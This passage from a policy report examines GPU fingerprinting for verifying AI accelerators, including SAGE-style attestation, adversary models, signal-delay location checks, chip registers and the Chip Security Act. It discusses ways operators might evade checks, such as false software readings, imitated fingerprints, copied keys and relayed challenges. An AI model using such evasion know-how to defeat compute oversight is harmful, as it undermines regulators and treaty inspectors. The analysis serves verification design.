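Software under the operator's control can report false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no classifier can detect this, however much it is improved, because it receives only what the software reports.

An unpredictable challenge partly solves this problem for timing fingerprints. An answer invented by the operator's software will be wrong unless the operator can work out the right one. A verifier can therefore accept an answer that arrives through untrusted software, but only if Tee and Happel's central condition holds. Power readings taken without a challenge lack this protection.

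A verifier can also check that the GPU is running the right program. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes two early systems for ordinary computers, SWATT and Pioneer, in which a program reads its own memory in an unpredictable order and the verifier times the result. Later researchers worked out conditions under which such a check would be provably secure, including incompressible memory contents and known time limits, but their analysis did not include an implementation on real hardware.

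*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a check of this kind built for NVIDIA's A100. The GPU receives a fresh challenge and computes a checksum over the checking program. If someone has altered the program, the checksum should be wrong or arrive late. The program has to be as fast as possible, because an operator who found a faster version could use the spare time to hide a change. It also occupies all the SMs and as many of their registers (their fastest storage) as it can, which leaves little room for other code.

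The system works under several assumptions:

- The verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, over a connection with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds.
- It knows the GPU's exact configuration, including the clock speed.
- No faster GPU is available to the adversary.
- The adversary has physical access to the machine but does not attack the chips themselves.

These assumptions would be hard to justify in Alder. The verifier in SAGE runs inside SGX, a protected area of an Intel processor, and trusts the GPU's driver. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites repeated practical attacks on SGX, and in Alder the operator would control both the processor and the driver. SAGE also doesn't identify an individual GPU, because another GPU of the same model can compute the same checksum.

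The verifier could avoid the operator's software by using its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp say that this would require physical access, a tamper-resistant way to read out the data, and probably continuous monitoring on site. Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the probe, but did not test this assumption. Kimpson's probe was on the GPU's auxiliary supply cable, so it missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board.

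Even a secure probe measures only the signal that reaches it. In vehicles, attackers changed the voltage at the sensor without changing the genuine controller's hardware. Nobody has shown that an operator could alter an accelerator's fingerprint in a similar way.

A tamper-evident enclosure can protect a probe by showing that someone has opened it, but only if an inspector checks. A tamper-proof enclosure is meant to prevent interference altogether. Baker and colleagues would ideally have both, but they list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems.

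### How much the adversary controls

The studies make very different assumptions about the adversary, so a method that resists one adversary may not resist another.

| Study | What the adversary controls | Main limit on the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Shin, on vehicle voltage | Software on a compromised controller | No physical access and no precise control of voltage |
| Alpay and Alpay | The machine that a customer rents | The guarantee covers only cooperative hosts |
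| Ivanov and colleagues | The host's software, with physical access to the machine | No physical attack on the chips and no faster GPU |
| Kimpson | The software on the GPU | No access to the probe and no adjustment to the detector |
| *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* | The host and the GPU, in the hardest case | Cannot solve the puzzles much faster than expected |
| Tee and Happel | The chip, including physical access | Cannot produce the answer in time without the chip |
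| Baker and colleagues | The chips and their surroundings, as a state | Depends on seals, inspections and other checks |

An attacker who remotely compromises a vehicle controller has little spare processing power, can't add equipment to the car, and has to deceive the monitoring system while the car is running. An accelerator operator, by contrast, can prepare for months between checks and measure its own chips as often as it likes. With 10,000 accelerators, it also has plenty of computing power for any simulation that can use it.

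A large company might have most of these advantages, and a state might also get help from a chip's designer or manufacturer. Kimpson notes that Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state that can run any code to disguise what its chips are doing, a stronger adversary than the one in his experiment.

A verifier in a data centre also has advantages over a car's monitoring system, which usually has to decide by itself within seconds. The verifier can return without warning, inspect the hardware and compare the fingerprint with other evidence. An operator who successfully imitates one chip may still have to explain a broken seal or an unexpected power reading.

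### Whether imitation could cost too much

A fingerprint can be useful even if another device could imitate it, as long as the imitation would cost the operator more than they would gain from it or carry too high a risk of discovery.

Verifiers may be able to prevent another device from passing as an enrolled accelerator. Every chip has its own variation, so a successful imitation of one might not work for the next. An H200's response also depends on how all its streaming multiprocessors behave together under a seed that the operator has not seen. Research on physical unclonable functions (PUFs) that are slow to simulate shows that a device's responses can, at least in theory, remain useful even when everyone knows how the device works.

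Tee and Happel propose using several fingerprinting programs, so that an operator would have to defeat all of them. The possibility of a new program in the next check might still deter an operator who had defeated the known ones. If an operator has a 50% chance of defeating each of five programs, and the chances are independent, it defeats all five about 3% of the time. If one good simulation of the chip would defeat all five, the chance is still 50%. Karimian warns that failures in connected security systems can be strongly linked, which is a reason to doubt the 3% figure.

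To hold a program in reserve, the verifier also has to run it on every chip at enrolment and keep both the program and the answers secret. Once the verifier uses the program in Alder, the operator can study it.

The history of PUFs is one reason not to rely on the difficulty of imitating a fingerprint. Their designers intended them to be hard to predict or copy, but researchers still defeated several of them. Tee and Happel's fingerprint uses hardware that NVIDIA designed for computing, so there is no particular reason to expect its responses to be unpredictable. Researchers have also imitated features of radio fingerprints that earlier work had called unforgeable.

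Copying a device may take too much work for a thief but not for a state. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) reports that copying one memory-based PUF took about twenty hours of laboratory time, and that each later copy took less than three. At those rates, 500 copies would take about 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. These figures can't be used to estimate how long it would take to imitate a GPU, which is far more complicated. According to the same review, one way of reading such a memory is infeasible when the memory is embedded in a larger chip, because there are too many connections.

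Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every implementation challenge they identified, across six largely independent layers of verification. But they expect that operators will be able to get around the layers that depend on hardware until research, including adversarial testing, has progressed substantially.

No published study appears to show that a GPU fingerprint can withstand a determined imitator with access to the chip and the fingerprinting program, or that one of the data-centre GPU fingerprints can be imitated well enough to deceive a verifier. How difficult imitation would be is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from results on radios, vehicles and purpose-built PUFs. Outside researchers could begin such a test with the code and data that Tee and Happel have published, and Tee and Happel say that inside knowledge of how GPUs work would greatly help.

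## Uses in chip registers, location checks and treaties

Most proposals for tracking AI accelerators rely on serial numbers, stored keys, inspections and network signal delays rather than fingerprints. Nobody knows how hard a GPU fingerprint would be to imitate, so fingerprinting is unlikely to replace these methods soon, but it could cover some of what they miss.

### A register from factory to disposal

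A chip register lists each accelerator by an identifier such as a serial number, and records its buyer and where it should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points to a similar system that mobile networks use against stolen phones. Each phone sends a unique number when it connects, and the network rejects any phone whose number is on a blocklist. A phone is of little use without a network, but an accelerator can train a model in a building with no outside connection, so a chip register has to rely on owners to report their chips or on inspectors to look for them.

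Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older way of tracking chips, in which employees watched a production run, travelled with the chips and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to use for millions of chips.

An inspector could use a fingerprint to check that a board still carries the same chip each time it changed hands, which a matching serial number doesn't prove. Police who seized a smuggled GPU with no label could also search the register by fingerprint for its original buyer, although searching many records requires a far lower false-accept rate than checking one.

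Disposal is harder to check because a broken chip can't run a fingerprinting program. The register would have to rely on serial numbers for many scrapped chips, so an operator could report a working chip as broken and fingerprinting would not detect the false report.

Enrolling every new chip seems feasible. With Tee and Happel's program, recording enough answers for five years of weekly checks takes about 1 hour and 40 minutes per chip. Enrolling four million chips a year would take about 6.7 million chip-hours, so around 765 chips would be being recorded at any moment.

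### Location from signal delay

IAPS compares three ways to find out where a chip is.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reports its own position, for instance from GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Easy to fake, and satellite signals may not reach into a data centre |
| The chip reports nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers | 50 to 500 metres | Insecure infrastructure, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
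| Servers time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Needs many secure servers in known places |

Equipment to fake a GPS signal costs as little as $200, so IAPS prefers the third method despite its poor precision. A server in a known place sends a message and times the reply. The message has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

r = ½ × t × v

where t is the round-trip time and v the signal's speed. In optical fibre, v is about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds therefore puts the responding machine at most

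½ × 0.79 × 200 = 79 km

from the server. Several servers give several circles, and the machine must be somewhere in the area where they all overlap.

The 79 km limit is calculated for a signal travelling through ordinary fibre. A radio link carries signals at nearly the full speed of light, which would raise the limit to about 118 km. A verifier could draw smaller circles by allowing for the usual internet congestion, but IAPS warns that an adversary with a private fibre line could avoid that congestion.

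A short delay shows that the responding machine is nearby, because a signal can't travel faster than light. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the machine is far away, because the operator may have held back the reply. Alpay and Alpay conclude that the verifier needs honest servers close to the declared site.

Their 2026 tests measured the delay between a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia and 30 reference points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out 9 of 11 false locations but could not exclude Reykjavik.

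They located a rented B200 far more precisely with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, they discarded one that reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its registered position was wrong. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device measured the 0.79 milliseconds in the example above. A V100 had no device so close by, and 167 devices placed it within 270 km.

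The B200 test located a computer on the network, not the GPU. The devices timed a connection to an open port, which a computer can answer without using its GPU. Alpay and Alpay store the network evidence in the same certificate as the GPU's map of memory delays, but the two measurements are separate, so the timing doesn't show that both came from the same place.

### Why a slow fingerprint blurs the location

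To locate the GPU itself, the verifier has to time an answer that only that GPU can give. The total time then includes the time the GPU spends computing:

t = 2d / v + c

where d is the distance and c the computing time. If the verifier is unsure of c by an amount Δc, the uncertainty in the distance is ½ × v × Δc. The table shows the effect of a 1% uncertainty in c.

| Computing time | Uncertainty in time | Uncertainty in distance |
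|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds | 29 milliseconds | 2,900 km |
| 150 milliseconds | 1.5 milliseconds | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 km |

The first row is for Tee and Happel's fingerprint on the H200. With that uncertainty, a verifier with a server in Tokyo could not tell whether the GPU was in Tokyo or in Beijing, about 2,100 km away. The second row is how long Laor and colleagues' prototype race took on ordinary desktop computers. Shorter runs may therefore be possible, but they leave less time to collect the small differences that identify the chip. No published study appears to have measured this trade-off on data-centre GPUs.

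A chip can sign a short message with a stored key much faster than it can run a fingerprinting program, so a signed reply locates the chip more precisely. But the reply is worthless if someone has copied the key. A verifier could use signed replies for routine location checks and an occasional fingerprint to test whether the key is still in the enrolled chip. A decoy with a copied key would then also have to imitate the fingerprint or relay the challenge to the real chip, though the relay's delay might go unnoticed in a 2.9-second run.

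IAPS notes that knowing which country a chip is in may be enough for some purposes. An export-control agency mainly needs to know that the chip is not in a restricted country, whereas a treaty inspector may need to know that it is in a particular building. Signal delay could help rule out a restricted country, but confirming the building requires an inspector or an on-site sensor.

### US legislation and Nvidia's software

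The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make checks of this kind a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed it and related bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Six days later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was then on track to pass that bill within days.

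The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which may differ from the final text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, as would a system that locates chips by signal delay. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator with advance notice could move chips before the auditors arrive.

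A fingerprint could fit this definition, but the committee's version also requires techniques to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. A method that researchers have tested on 24 GPUs, and never after a restart, would probably not qualify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar, similarly covers only measures that could be in place in about a year.

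Even the feasibility of simpler location checks is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

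Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software. The software can track processors for US government audits. A fingerprint could help an auditor confirm that the chip producing a report is the one Nvidia sold.

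The most recent detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It recommends a central system based on signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET expects such a system to help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", whereas IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET also suggests letting companies try different methods before the government mandates one. Such a trial period would let researchers test fingerprints on far more chips.

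A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A fingerprint can't distinguish these cases either.

### Inspections between rival states

Under export controls, the verifier is usually the government that regulates the chip's designer. Under a treaty, each state inspects the other, and at least one may also distrust the designer. A fingerprint would help an inspector confirm that the chip being tested is the one chosen at random from those listed in the declaration.

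Fingerprinting would also work well with tamper-evident seals. If an inspector finds a server's seal intact, the chips inside are probably the same ones, and there is little need to fingerprint them again. Fingerprinting matters before the inspector first closes the seal, because the wrong chips might already be inside, and again after a technician replaces a part or the seal is broken without explanation.

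Inspectors would then need few readings, but the readings could be years apart and often follow a repair. Researchers know least about GPU fingerprints under these conditions.

A working secure enclosure could make fingerprints less necessary, because it would prevent the operator from physically extracting the stored key or swapping the chip. Baker and colleagues still regard designing such enclosures as an unsolved problem, so fingerprints may be most useful before the enclosures become available.

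### Checking a rented GPU

Alpay and Alpay consider the simpler problem of a cloud customer whose provider might supply a cheaper GPU, move the job to another machine later or misstate the location. The customer can take a reading when the rental begins and compare later readings with it, which would show whether the GPU is still the same one. A class signature could show whether it is the model on the bill.

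The customer has no factory record, so the first reading describes whatever GPU the provider supplied. A later mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have moved the job after a hardware failure. The customer can ask the provider to explain a mismatch, and can leave if the answer is unconvincing.

This use fits the existing evidence best of the four. The readings are hours or weeks apart instead of years, each has to be compared with only one record, and a provider would gain far less from a successful imitation than a state would from hiding a training run. An outside auditor could also check the evidence without a GPU, because Alpay and Alpay reduce the measurements to a small certificate that anyone can verify.

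### Fingerprints compared with other identifiers

The methods differ in their costs and in the people a verifier has to trust.

| Method | Main cost | Chips already sold | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-read fingerprint | Enrolment time and secure storage of records | Possible, but late enrolment may record a substitute | Whoever enrolled the chip and keeps the record |
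| Stored key | Low if the chip already has one | Only models that have a key | The manufacturer and the chip's protection of the key |
| Serial number | Almost none | All | Whoever reads or reports the number |
| Tamper-evident seal | Repeated visits by inspectors | Inspectors can add one later | The inspectors and the maker of the seal |
| Secure enclosure | Development of new hardware | Depends on whether the enclosure fits existing servers | The designers and makers of the enclosure |

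A fingerprint is most useful for chips that have no usable key, such as many consumer GPUs, because the only alternative may be a serial number. Recent data-centre GPUs already have a key, so fingerprinting them is worthwhile only if a second check on that key is worth the extra work.

### Who keeps the records

CSET recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by the bureau run the servers.

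Fingerprints make this choice more sensitive because the enrolment records have to stay secret. If someone stole the whole database, the verifier would need new records for every chip in it, and operators would already have most of those chips.

Secrecy also makes disputes harder to settle. If the verifier reports a mismatch, the operator can't check it without seeing the enrolled record. An honest operator would have to trust the verifier's records as well as its conduct, which a rival state would find hard to accept. Chip designers would have a different problem, because they would be reporting on their own customers.

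Any register would also start with a large gap, because nobody is known to have fingerprinted the millions of data-centre GPUs now in use before they were sold. A verifier could fingerprint these chips later, under supervision, and recognise them from then on, but could not show that they were the chips originally sold to the operator.

A fingerprint check also can't distinguish an unenrolled chip from an enrolled chip whose fingerprint has drifted too far, because neither produces a match. The verifier would need the serial number, the stored key or the purchase records to tell them apart. If the operator never presents a chip, the register can show that it is missing only if it was enrolled, and can't show where it went.

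### What the operator has to reveal

An operator that obeys the rules may still have good reasons to resist these checks. IAPS stresses that location checks would let owners prove roughly where their chips are without letting regulators monitor the chips unilaterally. A delay measurement reveals little about a chip's work, but a full register is more sensitive because it could show a rival how much computing power a company or state has and where it is.

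Software fingerprints require the operator to run the verifier's code on machines that may hold valuable models, so the operator would reasonably want to inspect that code first. This conflicts with Tee and Happel's suggestion that the possibility of new, unseen programs could deter cheating. A program the operator has inspected is no longer unseen when it runs, but without inspection the operator has to trust that it doesn't copy anything from the chip.

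Physical sensors raise a similar problem. A current probe that can distinguish training from inference might also reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest verifier could keep the recordings for later analysis. A sensor that samples less often would limit this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy with far fewer samples, so the verifier could still recognise the type of work from a much less detailed signal. Nobody has tested whether such a signal would also be enough to fingerprint a device.

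Protection against spies can also remove evidence the verifier needs. Cankaya and colleagues' plan for monitoring a cluster's network traffic assumes that no information leaves by radio or through the power lines. An operator could try to ensure this by shielding the building, filtering its power supply or evening out the power its chips draw. Shielding and filters at the edge of the building could weaken the signal a meter outside picks up, but a probe on a GPU's cable would still work because it would be inside them. Evening out the power draw at each chip could hide the signal from the probe as well.

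Privacy measures can also affect timing fingerprints, even though these don't depend on emissions. Web browsers add random noise to their clocks, which makes it harder for a website to spy on other activity, and this noise made the fingerprints in Laor and colleagues' experiments less accurate. An agreement that relies on emissions or timing would have to specify which protections the operator may install and where the verifier may measure.
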